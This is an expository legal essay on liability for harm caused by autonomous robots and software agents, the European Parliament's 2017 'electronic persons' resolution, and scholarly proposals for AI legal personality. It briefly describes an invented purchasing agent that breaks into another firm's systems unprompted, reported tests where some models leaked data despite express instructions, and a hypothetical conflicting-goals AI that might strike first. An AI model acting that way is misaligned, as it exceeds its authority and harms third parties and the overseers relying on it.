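# Liability for harm by autonomous systems and the proposal for electronic persons

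## How liability for harm works, and where autonomous systems strain it

In private law, liability is the duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Where the two sides have no contract, the rules come from tort law, the law of wrongs between private parties. Those rules developed around human beings and the companies that act through them. An autonomous system is a robot or software agent that chooses its own steps without a human approving each one, such as a driverless taxi or an agent that plans a holiday and books the flights. When such a system causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, a court must either find a person or company to pay or leave the loss with the victim. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Judging that idea or its rivals requires knowing what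 a victim must prove today and where an autonomous system makes the proof harder.

In case A, the first of two invented cases, a retailer delivers groceries by robot. On the pavement the robot swerves and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a hip. The robot had passed its safety tests, nobody was steering it, and afterwards nobody can explain the swerve. In case B, a company uses a software agent to find cheaper suppliers. Without being told to, the agent enters another firm's ordering system and leaves it unusable for two days. The intrusion injures nobody, breaks no equipment and destroys no data, but the other firm loses two days of sales. In both cases, the developers are the business that built the AI model and a second business that built the robot or agent around it. The deployers are the retailer and the company looking for suppliers, which put the systems to use.

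### What a victim has to prove

The usual rule is fault liability, which common-law countries such as England call negligence. The claimant, the person suing, must prove four things. First, the defendant owed the claimant a *duty* of care, as a driver does to people on the road. Second, the defendant *breached* that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Third, the breach *caused* the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and was of a reasonably foreseeable kind. Fourth, the result was *damage* of a sort that the law compensates, which always includes an injury such as a broken hip but not always lost sales.

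The claimant must prove all four. English courts require proof that each is more likely than not. Most civil-law countries traditionally require the judge to be close to certain, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a survey of European tort law by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts appointed by the European Commission. A claimant with overwhelming evidence of carelessness still loses without sufficient proof that it caused the harm.

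Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the defendant breached a duty. From the nineteenth century on, legislators applied it to particular dangerous things that they still wanted people to use, including railways, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants. The victim need only show that the relevant risk materialised, which under some motor statutes means little more than showing that the car was in operation at the time. Germany makes the keeper of a car strictly liable, and its lawmakers deliberately kept that rule when they adapted the traffic code to automated vehicles. Defendants often get something in return for strict liability, usually a cap on damages.

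Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. The classic British case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, allowed a negligence claim against the producer of a bottle of ginger beer, rather than the retailer, over a snail inside it. The case arose in Scotland, but English courts follow it. Some fifty years later, a 1985 European directive, which a 2024 directive is now replacing, removed the need to prove carelessness. The claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused an injury or damaged a consumer's property. In most member states, the producer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

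Another rule, vicarious liability, makes employers liable for harm their employees cause. If a human courier carelessly runs into someone, the victim can claim from the courier's employer, who may have done nothing wrong. Countries differ on how far this goes. A German employer can avoid liability by showing that it chose and supervised the worker with care. An Austrian employer is liable in tort only for a helper who was unfit for the job or whom it knew to be dangerous. Every version involves two persons, one who did the harm and another who is liable for it.

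### Companies as legal persons

The courier's employer is probably a company, which is a person only because the law made it one. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Legal systems have granted it to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The temple and river examples come from *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The paper treats personality as a bundle of rights and duties that can differ between kinds of person.

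Most companies also have limited liability, which means that the company owes its own debts and shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a court orders a company with £50,000 in assets to pay a victim £1 million, the victim can collect at most £50,000, will probably have to share it with other creditors, and cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. In return for this protection, companies in England must make information about themselves public. They must register, disclose their directors and the people with significant control over them, and file accounts every year.

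Autonomous systems have no legal personality in English law. They cannot own property or be sued, so anyone harmed by one must sue a human being or a company connected with it.

### What autonomy changes

Somebody can have been careless even if nobody could have predicted exactly what an autonomous system would do. In English law, a very small risk can still be foreseeable, and nobody needs to have foreseen the exact mechanism of the harm. The Law Commission, which says that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", worked through an example close to case A. A household robot, thoroughly tested and designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them, injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can discover why. The defendants would argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but they would have trouble winning on that point, because a machine that moves around the same rooms as a child might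 hurt the child.

The defendants do better on breach. If they took every reasonable precaution, they were not careless, and the family recovers nothing from them in negligence. Autonomy strains fault liability most here, because the standard of care is unsettled. Judges have a fair idea of what a careful driver does, but the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found no established model of how a learning system should behave, and what a system does after months of learning may not trace back to any flaw in its original design. The only human act left to criticise may be the decision to sell the system, or to use it in that place. The group left open whether that decision is itself a breach.

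Opacity makes causation hard to prove. The same experts compared two smoke detectors that fail to sound. An inspector can see bad wiring in one, but finding a firmware error in the other takes someone who can analyse the code and judge whether it suits the hardware. The cause of a failure is harder still to find in a model that has been learning from outside data since its installation. The developer may guard the technical details as trade secrets, and even with full access its own engineers may be unable to explain a given output. The victim must pay for expert analysis before knowing whether the claim has any chance of success.

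Liability is also harder to assign when many businesses are involved. The steps listed by the Law Commission include collecting training data, training the model, adapting it to a task, building software around it, testing it, releasing it and monitoring it. A different company may handle each step, possibly in a different country. If an autonomous car hits a tree, the cause may be the hardware, the original software, a misreading of good data, a supply of bad data, a third party's faulty update, or the owner's failure to install an update that would have prevented the crash. Where the evidence does not establish which of several parties caused the harm, some European legal systems hold none of them liable. More commonly, each is liable for the whole sum, including those who did no harm. Some newer approaches make each party pay in proportion to the probability that it was the cause.

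Vicarious liability, which seems a natural solution to these problems, is unavailable in England because a robot is not a person and so cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else could be liable. The Expert Group thought this difference between human helpers and machines was hard to justify, since a business that replaces a human helper with a machine gets the same benefit and ought to bear the same liability. But it also recognised that, while a court judges a human courier by what a careful courier would have done, the equivalent standard for a robot is not obvious, particularly if the robot is safer than couriers on the whole.

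Some English lawyers find these difficulties manageable. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of that view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026, but it does not bind courts. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the drafters consider a careless user likely to be liable, along with the developer of a narrowly targeted application, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly escapes liability for uses it could not foresee. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *AI and liability* (2026) that the drafters would also extend an existing doctrine on causation to AI. Where several careless parties each contributed to a single harm, a material contribution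 by one of them can be enough to establish causation, even if nobody can show that the harm would not have happened without that party.

The drafters also thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what a system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much depends on how narrowly a court describes the "kind" of act. Collisions with pedestrians are plainly foreseeable for a delivery robot, but a sudden swerve on a dry, empty pavement after thousands of clean runs might not be.

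### Liability gaps and the responsibility gap

A victim can go unpaid for different reasons. Nobody may be liable, because everyone took reasonable care or because the law does not compensate that type of loss. Somebody may have been careless, but the victim cannot prove it. Or the victim may win in court against a defendant who has no money, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Each of these is a liability gap, although the Law Commission uses the term only for cases in which nobody is liable.

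A remedy for one of these gaps can leave the others open. Easier rules of proof don't help a pedestrian who was injured even though everyone took proper care. Strict liability makes a party liable but doesn't ensure that it can pay. Compulsory liability insurance provides money, but only once someone is liable. Some gaps are not defects in the law. People injure one another every day without being careless, and the injured bear much of that loss themselves. The Law Commission's test is whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

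Philosophers have a related worry about blame. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the user learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. The user is therefore responsible if a candle in normal use burns the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Learning machines don't fit this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must make errors to improve, so errors are part of its design. Human supervision often fails too, because the machine is faster than its supervisor or has better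 information. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. One of his examples is a robotic pet dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then gallops into a small child. He did not expect society to give up such machines.

The main reply to Matthias is that he should look for control in the decision to deploy the machine. Nobody could predict the gallop, but the manufacturer knew it was selling a machine that would alter its own gait in unplanned ways, and the parents, if the manufacturer told them, knew they were switching on such a machine near a child. People who choose to deploy something unpredictable remain answerable for that choice. Tort law treated animals similarly long before computers existed, by making it easier to claim against the keeper. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote,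 where he says a maker of self-adjusting lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warning of the dangers, though there may have been no safer system to sell instead.

The reply seems right about liability, but it settles less about blame, since a deployer who weighed the risk sensibly and had bad luck has done nothing shameful. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which takes his argument too far. A German car keeper pays for harm without being blamed for it, so a responsibility gap need not leave a victim unpaid. Conversely, a reckless company with no assets is fully to blame, but its victim still gets nothing.

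### The two victims under fault law

The pedestrian in case A has the easier start, because a broken hip is compensable everywhere, the businesses that put a robot on a public pavement would struggle to deny a duty to the people walking there, and a collision is an obvious risk. The difficulty begins with breach. The pedestrian must identify a precaution that the retailer or a developer failed to take, such as a lower speed, more testing or closer monitoring, and then show that its absence caused a swerve that nobody can explain. If a human courier had swerved through inattention, the employer would simply have had to pay, at least in England. In France, the keeper of a thing can be strictly liable for the harm it causes, which would spare the pedestrian from having to prove a lack of care. The pedestrian could also claim against the manufacturer for a defect, since the robot is a physical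 product.

The firm's claim in case B may fail before a court considers whether anyone was careless, because the firm suffered what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. According to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, some European legal systems do not protect against such loss in tort at all, and others do so only on further conditions, such as a contract between the parties or the breach of a specific rule of conduct. An early draft of the UK statement was more encouraging. The law firm Bristows reports in *Can AI be sued* that the draft treated the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. The firm in case B would still have to establish a duty of care, and English courts have traditionally been slow to find one owed to a stranger who has lost only money.

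If the firm gets past that, it has a respectable case on breach. The deployer gave an agent access to outside networks and apparently let it run unwatched. The intrusion is also hard to call unforeseeable, since the Law Commission describes tests on 16 advanced models in a simulated business, where some leaked sensitive information to fictional competitors despite express instructions not to. Claims that require knowledge or intent are weaker, because a person must have had that knowledge or intent, and no person at the deploying company knew what the agent was doing. Product liability doesn't help either, because the 1985 regime covers injury and damage to consumers' property but not a business's lost sales. Whittaker also notes that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" in the United Kingdom.

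## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017

The European Parliament votes on EU laws, but normally only the European Commission can propose them. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission can decline but must give its reasons (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017). Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons in such a request.

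### From draft to resolution

Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, became the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through the votes. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft dated 31 May, Delvaux (2016) called for strict liability as the general rule for robots, backed by compulsory insurance. She also asked the Commission to explore making the most sophisticated robots electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations".

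Some members of the committee thought any new liability law would be premature. In the European Parliament's *Amendment 1 - 132* (2016), three members, led by Therese Comodini Cachia, proposed recording the view of robotics researchers that a liability framework might come too early and hinder innovation. Their sentence does not appear in the final text, but the committee did soften much of the draft before approving it on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions.

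Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The press release of the day gave 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics*. As that headline suggests, the bigger dispute was over jobs. The plenary removed a passage on a general basic income, and Delvaux was openly disappointed. It also removed a request to let consumers claim collectively against manufacturers, which would have mattered more to victims. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists separate votes on four of the recitals about liability, but Parliament kept all four in the committee's wording.

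The final text differs from the draft on several points that bear on who pays:

| | Draft of May 2016 | Resolution of February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the new status | "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | "responsible for making good any damage they may cause" |
| Timing | none given | "in the long run" |
| Ordinary liability rules | insufficient for autonomous robots | an open question in one recital, though others still find them inadequate |
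| Basis of liability | strict liability as a rule | strict liability or "risk management", after a study by the Commission |
| Effect of greater autonomy | less responsibility for other parties | more responsibility for whoever trained the robot |
| Money in the compensation fund | could include investments, donations and payments for the robot's services | contributions from people and companies only |

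The committee had already made all these changes by January, and they appear in its report, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017). The change on autonomy did the most to weaken the case for electronic persons. Under the draft's formula, the humans' share of responsibility shrank as the robot became more autonomous, so someone or something else had to bear the rest. An electronic person with a fund could have done so. Under the adopted formula, greater autonomy increases the trainer's share, so no responsibility is left over.

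### The argument in the recitals

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with recitals, lettered paragraphs beginning "whereas", in which Parliament gives its reasons. Recitals Z to AI contain the argument on liability.

Parliament began by observing that some robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", which makes them more like agents. Delvaux's draft had called the decisions independent. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence, and added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature". So the argument does not depend on robots being conscious or having interests of their own.

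In recital AB, Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be considered a simple tool of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user. When a robot chooses its own steps, the damage it causes may not be traceable to any particular human. Recital AC addresses what a robot is in law and whether it needs its own legal category. Delvaux had listed the existing categories as natural persons, legal persons, animals and objects, but the final recital omits the list.

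Under the existing rules, as recital AD describes them, a robot cannot itself be liable. The rules cover cases in which the cause of the harm can be traced to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament concluded from this, in recital AF, that the traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not allow a victim to identify the party who owes compensation and make that party pay.

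Parliament also thought that product liability would not fill the gap. The 1985 directive covered only manufacturing defects, which victims had to prove. Robots that keep learning after they are sold would behave somewhat unpredictably, and Parliament thought the existing framework could not handle this. It saw a similar problem in contract law, where a machine might choose its own trading partners and negotiate the terms.

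But Parliament also conceded in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users "could be held strictly liable" for what a robot does. Delvaux's draft had given examples, such as a robot that the law classes as a dangerous object. Strict liability does not require tracing a decision back to a human, because the law assigns liability in advance by role, as German law does with the keeper of a car. A robot's autonomy does not make its keeper harder to find. If the retailer in case A were strictly liable for its delivery robots, the pedestrian would have to show that the robot caused the broken hip, but not why it swerved.

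Recital AF is therefore too sweeping. It describes a real difficulty under fault liability and in countries where no strict rule covers the robot, but that is at least as good a reason to extend strict liability as to create a new kind of person. Recital AH also describes the 1985 directive too narrowly, because bad design, as well as a manufacturing error, can make a product less safe than people are entitled to expect.

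### The options for liability

Parliament's requests on liability are in paragraphs 49 to 59. It asked for a law on the legal questions that robotics and AI might raise over the next 10 to 15 years. Whatever approach the Commission chose, Parliament said, the law should not restrict the type or amount of compensation merely because a "non-human agent" caused the harm, except for damage to property. The pedestrian in case A would keep a full claim for the broken hip. The firm in case B would gain little, because claims for pure economic loss face the same obstacles when a human causes the loss.

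Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate two models of liability, strict liability and a "risk management approach". The second would place liability on the person able, in certain circumstances, to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, whether or not that person had been negligent. In case A that could be the retailer, which decides where and when the robot runs, or the business that built the robot and can change its software. Parliament did not say how a court should choose between the retailer and the builder.

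Under paragraph 56, once the responsible parties are known, their liability should be proportional to the instructions given to the robot and to its degree of autonomy, so that longer training and a greater capacity to learn mean more responsibility for the trainer. Parliament warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills that a robot has taught itself. This distinction makes some sense for a household robot whose owner shows it what to do, but it is much harder to apply to case B, where one business trained the model, another built the agent around it, and the deployer only gave it a task. In the same paragraph, Parliament made the resolution's plainest statement on electronic persons, which is that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

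Parliament then suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund to compensate victims where no cover exists. Car insurance covers mistakes by human drivers, whereas insurance for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. In paragraph 59 Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". It gave six examples:

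- compulsory insurance, taken out by producers or owners, for the categories of robot that need it;
- a compensation fund with purposes beyond covering uninsured damage;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly buy insurance;
- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, with either a single fee or regular payments;
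- an individual registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who contributes and how far the fund's liability for property damage extends;
- in the long run, the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, "possibly" applying whenever robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

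Delvaux had originally written in the second item that the fund should not only cover uninsured damage but also hold money in the robot's interests, including payments for its work. The committee cut the second half of the sentence but kept "not only", so the fund's other purpose is missing from the final text.

Limited liability for contributors to the fund is hard to reconcile with the ban on restricting damages. Delvaux explained in the draft that the fund's limits would cap only claims for property damage. The resolution lacks that explanation, but its item on registration refers to property damage, which suggests that Parliament still had the same division in mind. In that case, the cap would not apply to a pedestrian's claim for injury, but it might apply to a claim for a crushed bicycle.

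### What the resolution left open

The resolution was not binding and did not change any rule that a court would apply to either case. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described it as a formal request for a legislative proposal. Electronic persons were a marginal part of that request. Parliament asked for a directive that followed the recommendations in an annex, where it called for compulsory insurance, a supplementary fund, registration of advanced robots, and access to source code after accidents. The annex does not mention electronic persons, which appear only among the options for the Commission to study.

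Parliament also did not specify any rights for an electronic person. To pay damages, a robot would presumably need at least to own money and to answer a claim in court, but the resolution contains no provision on either. It did not require anyone to give the robot assets. With the reference to the robot's earnings removed, the obvious source of money was a fund or an insurance policy financed by humans and companies, and Parliament already offered both as separate options. It also did not decide whether the robot's liability would replace that of the people behind it or add to it. This is crucial for victims, who would be worse off if they could claim only from a robot with no money instead of a solvent retailer.

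Parliament also gave no test for which robots were "the most sophisticated", so it is unclear which systems would have qualified. Its list of features for a "smart robot" made learning from experience optional but required "at least a minor physical support". The robot in case A meets that requirement because it has a body, but the agent in case B is software and would fall outside the definition unless the servers it runs on count as physical support.

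In his explanation of his vote, Andrejs Mamikins, a socialist like Delvaux, supported electronic personality as a way to make compensation easier when human responsibility "cannot be fully attributed" (European Parliament, 2017). Delvaux told the plenary that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of treating them as such, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, objected to both strict liability and electronic personality in the same debate, arguing that people could not be active users of robots if all responsibility moved to the machines or their manufacturers.

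### Press reports and the Commission's answer

Much of the press coverage gave a different impression. After the committee vote in January, The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* reported that members had voted to propose granting robots legal status, and quoted the draft as calling current rules "insufficient". MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* said the committee had approved electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", a phrase the committee had removed. Its amended report is dated 27 January, two weeks after the vote, so journalists were probably still working from the draft of the previous May. After the plenary, Gènéthique's *Delvaux report adopted* described a vote "for the creation of a 'legal identity' for robots".

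Parliament asked the Commission to study a possible future legal status for robots, and the only thing it specified about that status was a duty to pay for damage. It did not give robots rights or a legal identity. Its press statement, quoted in Post & Parcel's *MEPs vote for EU-wide robotics rules*, accurately described members as asking the Commission to "consider" the idea "in the long run".

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, gave the Commission's first answer in the debate on 15 February. According to The Parliament Magazine, he pointed out that EU rules on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots. He agreed that the complexity of digital technology made it hard to determine who was liable, and said that the Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the 1985 product liability directive. He wanted more testing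 and experience before the EU designed a legal framework. The magazine's account includes no reply on electronic persons.

The Commission replied in writing on 16 May 2017. The National Law Review summarised the reply as a set of initiatives on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. Parltrack lists the procedure as completed. The Commission later proposed new rules on fault and product liability for AI, but none that would make a robot an electronic person.

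## The case for giving autonomous systems legal personality

Lawyers were proposing legal personality for software long before the European Parliament voted on the idea in 2017, and they continued after the Commission left electronic persons out of its plans. Most of them propose something more modest than the term "electronic person" suggests. Their proposals for compensating victims do not require the machine to be conscious, and one of them does not create a new legal person.

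### Personality as a tool

The argument starts from how little the law has required of legal persons in the past. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, reduced the question of whether something should be a legal person to whether it can and should have a particular set of rights and duties. Inanimate things have had legal rights or duties before. Romans treated temples as holders of rights, and admiralty courts can bring proceedings against a ship and find it "guilty". In a 1925 Indian case, a court appointed counsel for a family idol in a dispute over its custody.

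Companies are the more useful precedent. A company has no mind, yet it owns warehouses, signs contracts and pays damages. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) traces this back to medieval guilds and seventeenth-century joint-stock companies, for which separate personality provided continuity and limited risk. According to *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017), English judges used little philosophical reasoning when they held in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) that a one-man company was a separate person. Supporters argue that if convenience was reason enough to give companies legal personality, it could be reason enough for robots too.

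Legal personality could give a victim a single defendant with assets. In case A, the pedestrian faces a retailer and two developers, each of which can blame the others. If the robot were a legal person with its own funds, the pedestrian could sue it and leave the three businesses to argue about their shares afterwards. Making a thing liable can also change how people behave. Solum notes that the law could make a tree liable for damage done by a falling branch, so that somebody calls the tree trimmers. This works only if the person who should call them loses something when the tree pays damages.

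Legal personality alone does not guarantee that a victim will be compensated. It allows the victim to sue the robot but does not settle when the robot should be liable. If the robot is liable only for carelessness, the victim must still show what a careful robot would have done. The robot also needs money to pay damages, which legal personality does not provide.

Chesterman rejects the company analogy because companies are groups of humans whose decisions can be traced to directors and shareholders, whereas an AI system is an artefact that may be opaque even to its makers. Solum had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that an AI system would have owners and programmers much as a company has shareholders and directors. This only partly answers the objection, because directors decide what their company does, while programmers often don't decide what a learning system does. But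 the difference matters less for compensation than it first appears, because a company's victims collect from its bank account whether or not anyone can explain its decisions.

### An insured trustee, and a registry without a person

Solum tested the idea with a thought experiment about a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. A program begins by helping a human trustee run large numbers of simple trusts. It picks shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns. Because it invests better than people do, those who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow its advice. Eventually someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle. Solum assumed that a company would own the hardware and software.

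The program has no assets to compensate a beneficiary for a careless investment. Solum proposed liability insurance, which might cost less for a program than for a human trustee. The trust or the program's owner would presumably pay the premiums. Lawsuits were a harder problem, because a client has to decide whether to settle and notice when its own lawyers are billing for unnecessary work. The trust's terms could let the program rely on its lawyers' advice or bring in a human trustee for the case. A court could also appoint a guardian *ad litem*, who conducts litigation for a party unable to do so. Solum thought the law should not accept AI trustees that would be unable to protect a trust whenever someone sued. Once the insurance ran out, the beneficiary would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer under product liability law.

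Solum's trust example is an easier case for legal personality than case A, because whoever sets up a trust can choose the program and check its insurance, and a pedestrian can do neither. It is also easier than case B, because Solum put deliberate wrongdoing aside on the grounds that his expert system "cannot steal or commit fraud". He concedes in a footnote that a more intelligent program might break the law on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information obtained from other programs. The purchasing agent in case B behaves more like that program, and Solum acknowledged that insurance may not cover intentional wrongs.

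*Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) proposed insuring autonomous programs without making them legal persons. Karnow, a technology lawyer in San Francisco, expected the test of proximate cause, which limits liability to harm closely enough connected with what the defendant did, to fail for networks of interacting programs. Under his proposal, a developer would submit an agent to a "Turing Registry", which would assess what the agent could decide alone, whether it obeyed remote instructions and which systems it might reach. The insurance premium would rise with the agent's intelligence. Certified agents would carry an encrypted mark, and airlines, hotels and other sites would refuse entry to agents without one.

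If a certified agent was involved in some damage, the Registry would pay from developers' premiums without investigating fault or proximate cause. One of Karnow's examples is a travel agent program that reserves five floors of a hotel over Christmas, to be safe. The Registry would answer the claim itself, so nobody would have to represent the agent in court. To protect its money, it could cap payments per agent, per site or per event, or pay only for immediate effects. Even without a cap, it was unclear what the scheme would cover. Karnow would have compensated for an aircraft that a certified program steered into a mountain, but he was unsure about a neighbourhood that lost its electricity.

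Karnow described the Registry as a technological mechanism and "not a new legal model". The registration number and fund that Parliament later listed in paragraph 59 closely resemble it. This precedent is awkward for supporters of personality because the Registry gives the victim a single payer without making any system a legal person.

### Agents with a company behind them

Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argued for the legal personhood of artificial agents and distinguished two forms. An agent with dependent personality would have rights and duties that somebody else exercised for it, while an agent with independent personality would exercise them itself. Dependence is common among existing legal persons. In an earlier paper, they noted that companies, children and people without mental capacity may all need others to act for them.

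On that model, a human or a company would represent the software in court, as a parent does a child. The model is weaker on compensation, because a judgment against a child with no property is worth very little, and the same would be true of a dependent software agent unless somebody had given it funds. When the funds ran out, the victim would need another defendant. The law of agency often provides one, because the principal, whoever appoints the agent, is bound by what the agent does within its authority. Much of the book applies that law to software, and the earlier paper accepts that software can make binding contracts for its user without being a person. Personality would mainly add a way to treat the software's own conduct as wrongful.

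Teubner, a German scholar of private law and legal sociology, builds his proposal in *Digital Personhood?* (2018) around that addition. He opposes full personality for software and wants a status fitted to each role. A software agent that makes uncertain decisions on a company's behalf would get just enough legal capacity to act as the company's representative. The agent's own misbehaviour would count as a breach of duty "for which the company must stand". The company would appear in court and pay any damages, so the agent would need no bank account. If the company could not pay, the victim would join its other creditors, just as the victim of a careless employee would.

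In England this would bring vicarious liability back into play, since the robot would have enough personality to commit a wrong.

Teubner adds two further statuses for cases where no single agent stands out. Where people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the law would treat the human-machine association as the party that made the contract or caused the harm. Where many algorithms interact, the law would make a "risk pool" liable for the whole chain of events without identifying an actor. Lawmakers would set the boundaries of a pool according to which risks people can sensibly manage together. They would also have to settle most of the hard questions: who pays into the pool, who defends its cases and what victims receive once it is empty.

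Other European scholars have taken similar approaches. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer (2019) borrows the German concept of partial legal capacity for a status halfway between object and person. Mocanu (2022) develops this idea in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, using the bundle theory of personality.

### A company with nobody in it

Bayern (2014) argues that software can already have most of what legal personality would give it, and proposes placing it in an American limited liability company (LLC) with no members. An operating agreement governs an American LLC, and the members can write it almost as they please. A founder sets up an LLC and signs an agreement under which the company will do whatever a given program determines. The founder then transfers the program's hardware to the company and withdraws. The software now directs a company that can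 own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. New York's statute normally allows an LLC 180 days without members, but lets the operating agreement set a different period. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) calls the result "basic legal personhood or at least a very close surrogate of it".

Bayern and colleagues imagine a cloud-storage service that collects payments, rents capacity from larger providers and retrieves customers' files, all without staff. The founder supplies the first assets, and the business may earn more. It could hire a lawyer if someone sued. If it became insolvent, its creditors would share its remaining assets, and the founder would have left long before.

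Other countries are less accommodating. Most German scholars accept a memberless private company only as a transitional stage before dissolution. In the United Kingdom, a limited liability partnership could in theory survive if its last two members left at the same moment, but Bayern and colleagues doubt it would last. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts. Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation on such an arrangement and take no position on whether it is desirable.

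The memberless company guarantees that there is an entity to sue, but its founder chooses how much money the company has. Critics of electronic persons emphasize this weakness.

### Choosing what goes into the bundle

Later writers have moved away from treating legal personality as all or nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and three co-authors, argues that societies confer personhood to solve practical problems and can split up the usual bundle of rights and responsibilities to do so. An agent that makes contracts might receive an identity that lets others trace and sanction it, without anyone first settling whether it is conscious. For liability, the bundle could be limited to the capacity to hold money or an insurance policy and the capacity to be sued, and a court could withhold the rest. Bayern and colleagues think judges might let a company run by software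 keep its property but not let it claim a free-speech right to influence elections. The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper raises legal personality for AI as a radical option but does not recommend it.

The American law professor Nadia Banteka proposes an inverted scale for legal personality in a chapter quoted in *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* (the title misspells her name). The more autonomy, awareness or intention a system has, the narrower its personality would be. If more autonomous systems got broader personality instead, as might seem natural, developers would escape more liability by releasing them.

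The article illustrates this with two examples of a power grid being taken down. In one, a model tells a user how to do it; in the other, an autonomous model does it unprompted. On the ordinary scale, the developer is liable for the advice but not for the model's own attack. The inverted scale reverses this, which gives the developer a reason to test the autonomous model thoroughly. The article notes that this helps less when the developer is bankrupt or unknown. The systems in cases A and B act without approval at each step, so they would sit near the narrow end of the scale, and Banteka's argument is therefore better read as limiting personality than as supporting it.

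Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend AI rights for a different reason, which is human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they imagine a capable AI system whose goals conflict with those of humans. Without legal rights, it can lose everything it has at any moment, including its existence, and it cannot enforce any promise made to it. Each side then does best by striking first, even though both would gain from peace. Salib and Goldstein would give such a system the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to it. Humans and the system could then trade in small steps, and either side would lose the gains from future trades if it attacked.

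This argument concerns conflict, and it depends on the system having lasting goals that property could serve. It has little bearing on accidents like the delivery robot's swerve, which did not result from a decision about whether to trade peacefully. But a court could take property from a system that owned some, which links the argument to proposals that agents should put up money in advance.

### Agents that post collateral

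Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks whether AI agents with no person or company behind them should have to hold assets as collateral, much as regulators require banks to maintain capital. The hope is that an agent would behave more carefully if it could lose those assets by breaking its obligations.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes how agents might hire one another on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The hiring agent would pay into a smart contract, code that holds the money and releases it when the second agent proves it has done the work. Because new agents own nothing, they could also stake their reputation, a score that reflects past performance and falls if they default.

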